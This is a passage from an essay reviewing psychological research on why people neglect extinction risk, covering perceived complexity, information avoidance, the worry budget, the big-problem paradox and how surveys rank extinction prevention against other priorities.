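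But these answers also came after prompts. The utopian text contrasted a perfect world with the permanent loss of "all of human knowledge and culture", which made one choice look much more attractive. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the paper, Schubert describes the public's judgments as relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about the subject. If he is right, the prompted answers may be no closer to a settled view than the unprompted ones.

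Even people who reject Parfit's view and care only about those alive now would rank extinction among the world's largest problems if they accepted 80,000 Hours' estimate of the risk. Its article puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 3% or more. With a world population of 10 billion, a 3% chance means 300 million expected deaths, which the article says is probably more than malaria and the other diseases of poverty will cause in that time.

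## 2013 to 2026: perceived complexity in votes, pandemics and climate surveys

The early surveys on extinction measured how likely and how bad people thought it would be, but not how hard they found it to understand. Researchers studying referendums, Covid-19 and climate change provided the evidence about complexity. Few of them set out to test Shepherd and Kay's explanation, in which people who can't follow an issue feel helpless, come to depend on the government, trust it more and then avoid information. But several measured one or two of these steps, often with far larger samples.

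### Swiss voters and their parliament

Swiss citizens vote on individual laws and constitutional changes up to four times a year, deciding between one and nine questions each time. Parliament recommends a yes or a no on each, and voters receive a booklet explaining the proposals beforehand. In *Bounded Rationality and Voting Decisions over 160 Years*, Stadelmann and Torgler (2013) used the results to ask whether people rely more on their representatives when they have more to decide. They analysed whether each canton (region) accepted or rejected the proposals in 555 national referendums from 1848 to 2009.

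When only one referendum was held on a day, a canton was 46 percentage points more likely to vote yes if parliament recommended a yes than if it recommended a no. With three referendums on the same day, that gap was 9 points larger. The researchers also used turnout to measure which questions on the same day attracted less attention. The gap was 6 to 7 points larger for questions with relatively low turnout.

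Official records since 1945 also list the recommendations of seven business, union and farming organisations. Voters tended to follow these, but no more on busy days than on quiet ones. So on busy days voters relied more on parliament in particular, rather than on advice in general. This resembles the 2011 post's claim that people leave complicated matters to existing institutions.

This is evidence of deference, but it doesn't show that voters wanted to avoid information. The people in the study had all turned out to vote, and following a recommendation is a way of using information. A voter with two hours to spare can spend all of it reading about one proposal, but only 40 minutes on each of three. Rational ignorance would predict that the voter relies on parliament for the rest. The study has no data on who read the booklet or how much individual voters trusted parliament.

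Stadelmann and Torgler measured complexity by the number of decisions voters faced on one day, not by what the proposals were about, so three simple questions count as more complex than one confusing tax reform. Their results are also for cantons rather than individual voters. Where a vote is close, a few people changing their minds can change the canton's answer, so a 9-point rise doesn't mean that an extra 9% of voters followed parliament.

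### Avoiding information about Covid-19

Covid-19 was a frightening global problem that nobody understood well at first, though it never threatened to cause extinction. In April and May 2022, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the roles of fear and powerlessness*, interviewed 557 Covid patients in temporary hospitals in Shanghai. Patients who saw the disease as riskier were more likely to say they had ignored information about it or hadn't wanted any more (a correlation of 0.28).

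The researchers had expected fear to explain this, but fear was almost unrelated to avoidance (0.05). Powerlessness, measured by asking whether patients felt unable to look after themselves or to do anything after catching the virus, correlated with avoidance at 0.26. In the researchers' statistical model, the path from risk through powerlessness to avoidance had a coefficient of 0.047, compared with 0.009 for the path from risk through fear and then powerlessness to avoidance, and 0.24 for the direct link between risk and avoidance. Powerlessness therefore accounts for a small part of the relationship between risk and avoidance, and fear matters only slightly, through its link to powerlessness.

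Powerlessness is close to the helplessness in Shepherd and Kay's chain, so this is some support for one of its steps. The questionnaire may also support the chain in another way, because two of the six statements on its risk scale were about not knowing what caused Covid and being unclear about the government's measures. Part of the link between "risk" and avoidance may therefore be a link between confusion and avoidance. Zhang and colleagues report results only for the whole scale, so we can't tell how large that part is.

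But these patients were already ill and in hospital, where advice on avoiding infection was of little use to them. Their avoidance scores also averaged only 2.34 out of 5, so most didn't report avoiding information.

A survey from the start of the pandemic measured separately how serious people thought the disease was and how likely they thought they were to catch it, which the hospital study had combined. Zhao and Liu (2021), in *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance?*, questioned 1,946 people across mainland China in late February 2020. The table shows how strongly each belief predicted seeking and avoiding information, on a standardised scale, after controlling for the other beliefs and people's emotions.

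| Belief | Seeking information | Avoiding information |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic is serious | 0.15 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| I am likely to catch Covid | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Masks and hand-washing work | 0.17 | −0.30 |
| I can easily follow this advice | 0.18 | 0.01 (not significant) |

People who believed more strongly that the pandemic was serious, which is the closest these studies come to measuring perceived scale, looked for more information. That is the opposite of what the 2011 post would predict. Avoiding information was more common among people who felt personally exposed, and much more common among those who doubted that the precautions worked. Fiske found something similar with nuclear war, where activists stood out for believing that citizens could prevent it. People have no precaution against extinction risks comparable to wearing a mask, which could lead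 them to avoid the subject however large or complex they think it is.

The same survey asked how much people knew about Covid and how much they thought they needed to know. Those whose knowledge fell further short of what they thought they needed looked for slightly less information (−0.09), although several theories predict that a shortfall makes people look for more. Shepherd and Kay would expect this result if people who feel ignorant tend to stay that way. But people who don't look for information will also know less, so the cause could run in the other direction. Nine in ten respondents were aged 18 to 40, so the results may not apply to older people, whom Covid put at greater risk.

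A third study, *Double burden of COVID-19 knowledge deficit*, found that people who were less able to find, understand and use health information avoided Covid news more. This held for every measure of that ability, after controlling for education and worry. It is the most direct evidence from the pandemic that difficulty goes with avoidance. People who were less worried or thought they were less at risk also avoided the news more, which contradicts the hospital study. The people in hospital may have been protecting themselves from distress, while these people probably weren't interested.

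### A complicated world and a hard problem

One study seems to show the opposite, linking belief in complexity with more caution. Kim (2023), in *Social and Health Beliefs Related to College Students' COVID-19 Preventive Behavior*, surveyed 200 South Korean students in 2022. Those who believed more strongly in "social complexity" saw more benefit in precautions such as masks (path coefficient 0.36), and those who saw more benefit took more precautions (0.41).

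The effect on behaviour was small at best. Multiplying the two steps gives an indirect effect of about 0.15, but the paper reports 0.94, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The simple correlation between social complexity and taking precautions was 0.05, close to zero.

Social complexity is a worldview. Students scored highly if they agreed with statements such as "People may behave in opposite ways on different occasions", and the concept also covers the belief that problems have more than one solution. Kim associates it with curiosity and a liking for variety. Shepherd and Kay's participants, by contrast, judged whether they could understand one particular subject. Someone can believe that people are endlessly variable and still find mask-wearing simple. The Korean students' results therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that complexity puts people off.

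### What people mean when they call climate action complex

Shepherd and Kay measured perceived complexity with a few questions of their own. In *Perceptions of complexity in sustainability*, Taavila, Rutjens and Jostmann (2025) set out to build a proper scale, using three online UK surveys with 1,176 people in total. They started from the psychologist Joachim Funke's list of six facets of complex problems. Their opening example, the choice between a plastic shopping bag and a reusable cotton one, helps explain each facet.

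| Funke's facet | What makes the problem complex | In the case of shopping bags |
|---|---|---|
| Intransparency | People can't see all the causes | Shoppers can't see how much water or energy went into a bag |
| Polytely | People have several goals that conflict | They want a bag that is cheap, convenient and green |
| Situational complexity | People must choose which of many factors matter most | Litter, water use and emissions all count |
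| Connectivity of variables | Changing one thing changes others | Cotton reduces plastic waste but takes a lot of water to grow |
| Dynamic developments | The situation changes unpredictably | A new recycling method could make plastic the better choice |
| Time-delayed effects | Results come long after the action | Plastic breaks down into harmful fragments over many years |

The cotton bag isn't even clearly better than a plastic one. Estimates of how many times someone must use it before it becomes the better choice mostly range from 50 to 150, but one is as high as 7,100.

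The researchers wrote 33 statements covering the six facets and asked 397 people how far they agreed with each. They then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to rate similarly. After they removed statements that fitted no group or more than one, 15 remained in three groups. One group consisted of positive statements about environmental action that seemed to belong together only because of their wording, so the researchers dropped it. They kept the four best statements from each of the other two groups, wrote four new ones about conflicting goals and added one about uncertainty, for a total of 13.

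In the second survey, of 388 people, one statement fitted poorly and they removed it. The 12 that remained fell into three groups, and a preregistered survey of another 392 people confirmed this structure:

- **Effectiveness uncertainty** (five statements): it is hard to know which actions help the environment, or when.
- **Unintended side effects** (four): a change meant to help may do harm in another way.
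- **Goal conflict** (three): helping the environment may cost money, comfort or freedom.

Funke's six facets had become three because people didn't distinguish between sources of uncertainty. They felt unsure that an action would work whether its effects were hidden, delayed or likely to change.

People who scored higher on the scale were more sceptical about climate change, less supportive of climate policies and less inclined to live sustainably. The second survey also included two simpler measures of complexity. One used three questions adapted from Shepherd and Kay, such as whether the number of things to consider was overwhelming. For the other, people rated from 1 to 7 how complex it was to tackle climate change. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with people's attitudes.

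| Measure of complexity | Climate scepticism | Support for climate policies | Intention to live sustainably |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 statements | 0.49 | −0.49 | −0.51 |
| Difficulty of understanding (from Shepherd and Kay) | 0.23 | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| A single rating of complexity | 0.13 | −0.19 | −0.16 |

Taavila and colleagues regard the top row as a sign that their scale works better than the older measures. But the differences between the rows may also mean that complexity matters rather little. When people simply said how complex the problem was, their answers explained only about 2% to 4% of the variation in these attitudes. The 12 statements explained about a quarter, but several of them are about action being useless or costly. Someone who expects to lose money and comfort has a reason to oppose climate policies even if the problem doesn't seem complex to them.

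The scale also overlaps with the scepticism questionnaire whose scores it is used to predict. One of its statements is that lifestyle changes may turn out to be ineffective, and the questionnaire includes "Trying to solve environmental problems is a waste of time". Anyone who agrees with the second statement will probably agree with the first, which raises the correlation between the two measures.

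In the third survey, the association with the measure taken from Shepherd and Kay reversed. Among people with similar scores on the 12 statements, similar politics and similar backgrounds, those who felt more overwhelmed supported climate policies slightly more (a standardised coefficient of 0.17) and were less sceptical (−0.13). Perhaps people who care about the climate think more about their choices and so find them harder. But the effect may not be real, because the second survey didn't clearly show it and closely related predictors can produce odd results in the same model.

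All these results are correlations, as the researchers stress, and people's attitudes could easily affect how complex they find the issue, rather than the reverse. A person who dislikes flight taxes can say that the climate is too complicated for anyone to know whether they would work, which sounds more reasonable than not wanting to pay. Kay later co-wrote a paper on this kind of thinking, called solution aversion, in which people play down a problem because they dislike the proposed remedies. Right-wing respondents in the second survey did see slightly more complexity (0.19), which fits this explanation. The 12 statements still predicted attitudes after the researchers allowed for political views, but that doesn't rule out solution aversion, because people who aren't right-wing can also want an excuse.

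The surveys also measured worry about climate change, but the paper's main text gives no correlation between worry and perceived complexity. This omission matters because Shepherd and Kay's explanation is meant for people who think a problem is important. If worried people who find the subject complex are as keen to act as other worried people, the correlations above may come mainly from people who were never concerned.

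The results for past behaviour were inconclusive. More than 70% of respondents had taken none of four actions, such as attending a climate protest, in the past year. In the second survey, responses to the 12 statements helped predict who had acted, but in the third they did not.

### The worry budget

The worry budget hypothesis, also called the "finite pool of worry", is another possible explanation for inattention, and it doesn't depend on scale or complexity. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a new threat leaves less of it for old ones. The psychologist Elke Weber developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and two later studies found that the recession of 2008 displaced concern about climate change. If the hypothesis is right, extinction may get little attention because bills, illness and wars already take up people's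 capacity for worry.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, questioned the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country was still under strict Covid lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the rating fell by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

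But people talked about it much less. In the year before March 2020, the word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of tweets with a UK location. Over the next six months it appeared in 0.064%, a fall of more than half. Tweets about Covid can't have caused this just by increasing the total number of tweets, since only 1.5% contained the word "covid".

Concern about climate change held up while its salience collapsed, at least among people who used Twitter. Attention seems to be limited, and people can stop thinking about a danger without deciding it is less serious. The same could be true of extinction, which most people call important when asked but few bring up. The UK survey isn't conclusive about worry, though, because it asked how serious and how real people thought climate change was, not how they felt about it. Youth climate strikes and wildfires in Australia between the two surveys may also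 have offset some of the pandemic's effect.

Some researchers suspect that concern about one threat can instead raise concern about another. Someone who learns from a pandemic that the world needs collective action might apply the lesson to the climate. Ann Bostrom (the risk researcher, not the philosopher Nick Bostrom), Böhm and colleagues call this "crowding-in" in *Credible Threat* (2020). In April 2020, they randomly assigned 3,203 US adults to answer questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. At the end, 800 of them saw six research programmes, three for each threat, and ticked those they thought the government should fund.

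| Average number supported, out of three | After questions about coronavirus | After questions about climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic research | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| Climate research | 0.61 | 1.00 |

People favoured research on whichever of the two threats they had just been asked about, which is consistent with the worry budget. But the survey had no comparison group that was asked about neither, so we can't tell whether thinking about the virus reduced support for climate research or thinking about the climate increased it.

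People who supported more pandemic research also tended to support more climate research, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for politics. This is the evidence for crowding-in, the idea that concern about one threat raises concern about another, but it is weak because some people may simply like publicly funded research. A proper test would increase concern about one threat and measure whether concern about the other also rises. Still, the correlation makes it hard to believe that concern is so limited that everyone who cares about one global danger must neglect the rest.

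Later work has not settled the question. A 2025 review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, calls the evidence mixed. It cites studies in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic and armed conflicts, but points out that worry and anxiety are different.

The American survey also bears on complexity. Bostrom and colleagues asked how well informed people felt about climate change and the coronavirus, and how well they thought science understood them. For both threats, these answers had no clear link to support for research once the researchers controlled for how threatening people found them. People who felt more threatened supported more research. The measure of perceived threat included how serious a threat people thought each posed to humankind.

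### Why people avoid the news

Many people learn about global dangers mainly from the news, and a growing number say they avoid it. In *Bad News Overload?*, Richter (2026) reports that 42% of respondents across 48 countries sometimes or often actively avoided the news in 2026, up from 29% in 2017. The figures come from the Digital News Report, an annual survey by the Reuters Institute at Oxford University.

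People's main reasons for avoiding the news have little to do with complexity. In the previous year's survey, 39% blamed its effect on their mood, 31% the amount of news, 30% too much coverage of war and 29% too much coverage of politics, according to Singh (2026), in *Why 40% of people are avoiding news worldwide?* These reasons don't include difficulty following the news or feeling helpless when reading it, though someone who feels helpless might well describe this as an effect on their mood. People in Shepherd and Kay's study of recession headlines may also have been protecting their mood.

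The Reuters Institute's *Young people and the news* (2026) describes young people who find traditional news irrelevant, difficult to understand or biased against people their age. It's hard to know whether simpler reporting would win them back, because these complaints appear together and someone who finds a story irrelevant has little reason to work at understanding it.

These surveys also rely on people's own accounts of why they avoid the news, and people may not know. Shepherd and Kay's explanation involves a motive that people are often unaware of, so the absence of "I want to keep trusting the government" from the list isn't evidence against it. News avoidance also covers many topics, and someone who avoids reports about war might still read about asteroids.

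### Complexity and willingness to learn about extinction

An unfamiliar technical subject doesn't necessarily put people off. Gakpo, Gulabrai and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. consumers' processing of information about CRISPR-edited pork products*, surveyed 2,006 Americans about meat from pigs whose genes were edited with CRISPR. On seven-point scales, people averaged 4.88 for planning to look for information and 3.33 for avoiding it. Probably few of them went on to look, since it is easier to state an intention than to act on it. But their answers don't suggest a widespread wish to avoid the subject.

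Respondents also said how easily they could get information about the pork from various sources. Those who thought they could easily get it from the news media were more inclined to avoid the subject, while those who thought they could easily get it from university advisory services were more inclined to look into it. Ease of access therefore had no consistent relationship with avoidance, and the survey did not measure how complex people found gene editing itself.

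No published study appears to have asked people how complex they find an existential risk and also measured whether they want to learn about it. The closest studies each lack part of this. Bostrom and colleagues asked about threats to humankind and how well people understood them, but not about willingness to learn. Zhao and Liu measured how people looked for information about a pandemic, but not how complex they found it. The first survey by Taavila and colleagues asked about complexity and about engagement with information on climate change, but the researchers used the engagement measure only to gauge how familiar people were with the subject and dropped it from the later surveys to save time. Their 12 statements are also about household choices, such as shopping bags, that have little to do with extinction.

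The missing study would not be hard to run. Researchers could ask people how well they understand engineered pandemics, how complex the causes seem and whether they think anything can be done. These would be separate questions, because the climate surveys suggest that these perceptions have different effects. Researchers could then offer a short article on the subject and record who opens it. To find out whether complexity causes inattention, they would also need to randomly vary how complex the subject seems.

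## 2024 and 2025: learning that a problem is common makes it seem less harmful

The 2011 forum post also claimed that people avoid learning about a problem because it looks large, but none of Shepherd and Kay's experiments varied a problem's size. The closest later work is Eskreis-Winkler, Troncoso Peres and Fishbach's *The Bigger the Problem the Littler*, published online in October 2024 and in print in April 2025. In 15 studies with 2,636 participants, the researchers found that people who learn that a problem is common judge it less harmful to each person who has it. The researchers called this the big-problem paradox.

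### Breadth and depth

Eskreis-Winkler and her co-authors divide a problem's severity into breadth (prevalence), the number of people it affects, and depth, the harm to each of them. *The Big Problem Paradox* (2025), a Conversable Economist blog post about the research, quotes their main hypothesis that people use one to guess the other. The number of people who have an illness doesn't by itself show how ill each patient is, but people seem to think it does. Fishbach gives the example of hearing that many people don't finish college and concluding, "Probably it won't affect their lives that much."

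Unlike scope neglect and psychic numbing, the paradox concerns what people believe the harm to be, so their answers can be right or wrong.

### One case, judged twice

In many of the experiments, people judged a single case, learned how many others there were, and then judged the same case again. Kellogg Insight's *Why Big Problems Can Feel Small* (2025) describes one with more than 300 Chicago residents. Each read about one local problem: a restaurant that had failed a health inspection, a building that violated safety rules, or a toddler who had not been vaccinated against measles. They rated how likely it was to cause harm, from 1 to 100, and then learned how common the problem was. For example, some learned that inspectors had cited over 10,000 Chicago buildings for code violations. When they rated the same case again, the average rating was lower for all three problems.

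After seeing real advertisements that said 75% of patients don't follow their prescriptions, about 120 employees at a pharmaceutical company's conference thought a patient who wasn't taking medication as prescribed was less likely to end up in hospital. Chicago Booth Review's *The Big Problem Paradox* reports that people lowered their estimate of the chance that one drunk driver would cause a fatal accident when they learned that 4.2 million people drive drunk each month.

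The breast cancer study is more revealing because doctors know the real risk roughly. In one version, described in the online supplement to *The Bigger the Problem the Littler*, 50 women read about J.L., who has a mutation in the BRCA gene. On average they put her lifetime chance of breast cancer at 54.3%. After learning that over 300,000 American women have such a mutation, they lowered it to 46.6% (d = 0.47). The supplement gives the real risk as up to 80%, so the women's estimates started too low and then moved further from the truth. (The reference for the 80% figure is to a paper on behaviour analysis, apparently by mistake.) In the main paper's version, the researchers paid women for accurate answers and left out the gene's name so that nobody could look it up, and the effect was similar.

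Participants who answer the same question before and after reading a new fact may guess that the researchers want a different answer. Another study in the supplement avoids this by asking only once. Its 203 participants all read about Sami, a child with lead poisoning, and rated how likely he was to develop severe symptoms. The average rating was 58.2 out of 100 among those who learned nothing about prevalence and 46.4 among those who also read that about 1.2 million American children have lead poisoning (d = 0.44). Those 1.2 million are under 2% of the country's children, so the effect can occur even when a problem is limited to a small share of people.

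### Somebody must have dealt with it

The researchers attribute the effect to optimism. Earlier work by the psychologist Jeremy Clifton and others suggested that most people see the world as basically safe. Someone who sees it that way would infer that a common problem is either mild or already under control, because otherwise somebody would have done something about it.

To test this, they asked 200 people about a suburban family that had found polyamide, polyester and other chemicals in its drinking water. Some participants also learned that these chemicals are common in tap water. These participants were more likely than the rest to think that the family wouldn't get sick, and also that the government had tested the water and made sure it was safe.

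The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people gave both answers in the same survey. They may have first decided that the water was harmless and then assumed that the government must have checked it.

If optimism is responsible, the effect should weaken when people expect things to go badly. In a further experiment, more than 100 people read about contaminated water in either a wealthy or a poor neighbourhood. The two universities' magazines describe the result differently. Chicago Booth Review reports that people no longer thought common contaminants would do less harm when the neighbourhood was poor. Kellogg Insight reports that the effect was smaller but still present, and Progress-Focused's *The Big Problem Paradox* (2024), a blog summary, agrees with Kellogg.

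It is unclear which account is right. The magazines could be describing different experiments, since the researchers preregistered a Study 4a and a Study 4b. Or one writer may have treated a small, nonsignificant drop as no drop. With perhaps 50 people per neighbourhood, a small drop would be hard to distinguish from none. The breast cancer study in the supplement also had 50 people, and its 95% confidence interval for d ran from 0.17 to 0.76, so a study of that size could easily miss a true effect of 0.2.

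According to all three accounts, the effect was weaker for the poor family, as the explanation predicts. But optimism isn't the only difference between the neighbourhoods. People may assume that a poor family has older pipes or worse medical care, which would make other households' good health weaker evidence of that family's health.

### Less help for a friend

The paper's last experiments, which Eskreis-Winkler considers the most important, were about action. People imagined a friend with chest pain, estimated the danger and rated how motivated they would be to get the friend urgent medical attention. Those who learned that over 9 million American adults have chest pain each year thought the friend was in less danger and felt less motivated to help. The researchers found the same for suicidal thoughts, and note that helping less in these cases goes against clinical guidelines.

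In another study, people saw online profiles of two girls, one who needed ulcer surgery and one who needed surgery on her upper digestive tract. The researchers said they could pay for only one operation. People who learned that ulcer surgery was common and the other operation rare thought the ulcer was less severe and preferred to help the other girl.

That preference is sensible. The money would help one girl however many others were waiting, so choosing whoever seems worse off doesn't neglect a large problem. Learning how common a medical condition is also made people less willing to support funding for it, a more worrying result that Kellogg Insight mentions only briefly. A fund for a common condition can help more people, so a higher number of patients should make people more willing to support it.

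None of these studies appears to have measured willingness to learn. Someone who thinks chest pain is usually harmless may have less reason to read about it, but may also be more comfortable doing so.

### Fifteen successes out of fifteen

No independent team appears to have published a direct replication, and a critical post on the blog erikgahner.dk gives reasons to want one. The 15 studies averaged about 175 participants each, and some had fewer than 100. Yet every study found the predicted effect. The smallest effect size (d) was 0.30, and a few were above 1.

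Small studies should sometimes miss an effect even when it is real. If each of the 15 studies had a 90% chance of detecting its effect, all 15 would do so only about one time in five (0.9<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.21). If each had an 80% chance, a common target when researchers choose a sample size, all 15 would do so about one time in 28.

Almost all the studies were preregistered, but researchers don't have to publish every study they preregister. The blog post shows that the researchers' public data page once held a file for a "Study 1d", which isn't in the paper, and that they removed two datasets in November 2023. The researchers also mention pilot studies without describing them. They preregistered Study 6 after submitting the paper, probably because reviewers had asked for more evidence. According to the post, reordering studies and taking years over a project are normal, but the problem is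 that readers can't tell how many studies the researchers ran or why they left some out.

The true effects are therefore probably smaller than the published ones, though the basic finding looks less fragile than Shepherd and Kay's. Both experiments in the supplement had p-values of .002, whereas several of theirs were close to .05. The participants also included people on the street in downtown Chicago and staff at a conference, in addition to the usual online volunteers.

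### A large number, or any number

Most of the experiments compared people who saw a figure for how common a problem is with people who didn't, or compared the same people before and after they saw it. These comparisons don't show that a larger figure makes a problem seem less harmful than a smaller one does.

Yu's doctoral dissertation, *Consumer Inferences and Heuristics Under Incomplete Information* (2025), did compare high prevalence with low. In two of its experiments, each with about 200 people, participants imagined that their laptop had broken down and that a technician told them how common the fault was. They then rated how serious it was from 1 to 9.

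| What the technician said | Fault is common | Fault is rare |
|---|---|---|
| "Very common" or "very rare" | 4.30 | 6.10 |
| 85% or 5% of laptops of this model may have it | 6.72 | 5.74 |

Participants thought the common fault was less serious when its frequency was described in words, as the big-problem paradox would suggest, but more serious when it was given as a number. Yu's explanation is that words lead people to think about how the world generally works, where common faults are usually minor, while a figure for their own model makes them think about their own laptop, and 85% suggests it was badly made. In later experiments, Yu also tried figures for laptops in general, which are closer to "4.2 million people drive drunk". In one experiment, participants thought a fault was more serious if it affected 60% of laptops than if it affected 10%. Another compared 60% with 5% and found no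 clear difference.

Yu notes that whether people have a figure is a different question from how high the figure is, so these results don't contradict the paradox. But they suggest that the title *The Bigger the Problem the Littler* is too strong. A case may seem milder because people learn that there are many others, and the exact number may matter little beyond that.

Older experiments had similar results. Konis, Haran and colleagues (2016), in *A Sorrow Shared Is a Sorrow Halved*, had 127 people read about a dentist who goes fishing and postpones the appointments of patients in pain. Participants named the smallest sum that would compensate each patient. This sum averaged $2,562 when there was one patient, $981 when there were three and $1,444 when there were ten. The drop from one patient to several was significant, but the difference between three and ten was not.

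If the effect works like this, it can't explain why the very largest problems get the least attention, because people would lower their estimate of the harm per person by about the same amount whether a danger threatened ten thousand people or everyone.

### When the inference is reasonable

Eskreis-Winkler and her co-authors treat the paradox as a distortion of judgement, but the response is sometimes reasonable. People who already have a rough idea of the total harm should lower their estimate of the harm per case when they learn that there are more cases, because the same total is divided among more of them.

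Participants who lowered their estimate of the danger from each drunk driver after learning how many there are may well have become more accurate. Suppose drunk drivers kill 10,000 Americans a year. If 4.2 million people drive drunk each month, that makes about 50 million over the year, counting each person once for every month they do it, or one death for every 5,000. Someone who knew the death toll but thought only 420,000 people drove drunk each month would have calculated one death for every 500. On learning the true number, they should cut their estimate of the danger from each driver by nine tenths.

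Another justification Yu gives is that common product faults tend to be minor, because if a fault were both common and severe, the manufacturer would make fixing it a priority or customers would stop buying the product. The rule that common problems are less harmful works only where somebody can fix them. Across types of cancer, Yu found almost no correlation (0.098) between how common a cancer is and how many patients survive for five years.

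The inference goes wrong most clearly in the breast cancer study. Chest pain is a mixed case. Most of it may be harmless, so people can be right to lower their estimate of the danger, but they can still be wrong to help less, because a friend who has chest pain should see a doctor at once.

Inferences about the size of the harm can't explain all of the effect. In another experiment by Konis and colleagues, 91 people read about a financial adviser whose negligence cost each client exactly $2,500. They judged how hurt each client was, how far the adviser had betrayed the client's trust and how guilty he should feel. Their ratings averaged 6.34 out of 10 when there was one client and 5.63 when there were five. The ratings were no higher when the five clients didn't know about each other, so participants weren't simply assuming that the victims could console one another.

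### Less harm per case, more harm in total

People can think a problem is less harmful to each person affected and still think it does more harm in total. Suppose someone believes that 200,000 American children have lead poisoning and that each has a 58% chance of severe symptoms. They expect 116,000 severe cases. They then learn that 1.2 million children have it and, like the average participant in the study, lower their estimate of the chance to about 46%. They now expect 552,000 severe cases, nearly five times as many.

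The expected total would fall only if they lowered the chance to below 10% or had believed from the start that more than about 950,000 children were affected. Most people probably start with too low a number. Later work by Eskreis-Winkler and other colleagues found that people systematically underestimate how often things go wrong in the world, according to *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026).

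The answers about the dentist follow the same pattern. Multiplying the compensation by the number of patients gives a total that rose from $2,562 for one patient to $2,943 for three and $14,444 for ten. But support for suing the dentist or suspending his licence was lower with three patients (3.23) or ten (4.15) than with one (5.72). People evidently didn't do the multiplication when deciding how to respond. (They may also have blamed him more for abandoning a single patient, whom he could easily have treated before he left.) Lower estimates of individual harm could therefore reduce attention to a problem even if people's own figures imply that it is getting worse.

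### Does the paradox apply to extinction?

Extinction has no current cases, so people can't infer from its prevalence that a typical case is mild. An article can say that extinction would kill 8 billion people, but that number describes a possible future event and already specifies that each person dies, so readers can't conclude from it that the harm to each person would be bearable.

People can still doubt that the catastrophe will happen, and warnings about it can be common or rare. A writer might list dozens of nuclear false alarms to show how close the world has come to war, but readers may conclude that false alarms aren't very dangerous, since there have been so many and none led to a missile launch. Nobody appears to have tested this. It would differ from the effect in the experiments because it would lower people's estimate of how likely a disaster is, rather than their estimate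 of how much it would harm each victim.

The belief that someone must already be handling a big problem could carry over more directly. It resembles the trust in government that Shepherd and Kay proposed as a reason for avoiding information, but people could form it without feeling confused or wanting to stay ignorant. The tap-water study is also the closest thing to evidence for the forum post's claim that people leave larger problems to the government, because participants who learned the chemicals were common were more likely to think officials had made the water safe.

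It is reasonable to guess that a chemical common in tap water is less harmful. If a chemical that millions of people drink made them ill, many would complain, and regulators would have had years to respond. Extinction provides no such feedback, because there are no earlier victims to complain and regulators would get no second attempt. People may still make the same assumption about extinction risks, with less justification.

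The little evidence there is suggests that people mostly don't believe the risk of extinction is already being dealt with. In the 2018 survey of 395 Americans, respondents typically rated the priority that the government gives to preventing extinction far below the priority they thought it should give. But someone could also give a low rating because they think there is little for the government to do.

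The paradox also seems to depend on optimism. In Randle and Eckersley's survey, people who thought extinction likely also tended to worry more about other things, so they may be the least inclined to assume that somebody has taken care of the risk. The paradox is more likely to affect people who see the world as safe, and many of them may already think extinction too unlikely to bother with.

Researchers could test this by describing the same engineered virus as a threat to one city, one country or the whole world, while keeping the chance of an outbreak and the risk to each person in the threatened area the same. They would ask participants whether the authorities have the threat under control, then offer them an article about it. If the forum post is right about scale, people who read about the worldwide threat would be the most confident in the authorities and the least likely to open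 the article.

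## 2024 to 2026: how people rank preventing extinction against other aims

Someone can accept that extinction would be an enormous loss, think it fairly likely, and still want the government to fix hospitals first. Coleman and colleagues tested for this among 2,147 people, in the studies that produced the median estimates of 5% and 15% mentioned earlier. The studies first appeared in 2024 as the working paper *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, and the final version came out in February 2026.

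| Study | Participants | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 185 Americans, July 2022 | Asked how likely extinction is, how likely it would have to be to come first, and how much to spend on preventing it |
| 1b | 143 people in China, February 2023 | Asked the same two questions about likelihood |
| 2 | 251 Americans, March 2024 | Had people rank eight issues |
| 3 | 1,000 Americans, January 2023 | Asked half of them about a threat to one city first |
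| 4 | 568 Americans, March 2023 | Taught half of them to multiply probability by harm |

### Sixth out of eight

In Study 1a, the median respondent thought that the world spends 2% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and ought to spend 11%. It is safer to read these answers as a wish for several times current spending than to take the percentages literally. The 2% estimate is surely far too high, and 11% is about what the world spends on health care, which few respondents can have meant. In the same survey, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

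People answered differently when they had to compare. In Study 2 they ranked eight issues from 1 (most important) to 8.

| Issue | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 |
| Improving education | 3.45 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 |
| Reducing risks of human extinction | 5.32 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 |

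People disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about anything else on the list. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.73, compared with 2.29 if everyone had ranked it at random. Many people must therefore have put it near the top and many near the bottom, so its overall rank of sixth matches few people's views.

The wording of the comparison matters too. Schubert and colleagues had asked 183 Americans whether funding work to prevent extinction was more or less important than funding other areas of government, such as education and healthcare. The average answer was 5.43 out of 7, in favor of preventing extinction. Preventing extinction therefore ranked well against "other areas" as a group, even though it ranked badly when compared with healthcare and education specifically.

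Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to become the very highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the US and 40% in China. Of those surveyed, 71% in the US and 64% in China named a figure higher than their own estimate of the risk.

Of these same 185 Americans, 63% had agreed that preventing extinction should already be the highest priority. Since 71% said extinction wasn't likely enough to be the highest priority, at least 34% gave both answers. People who agreed with the first statement probably meant that extinction matters a great deal.

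### What 5% and 30% mean in deaths

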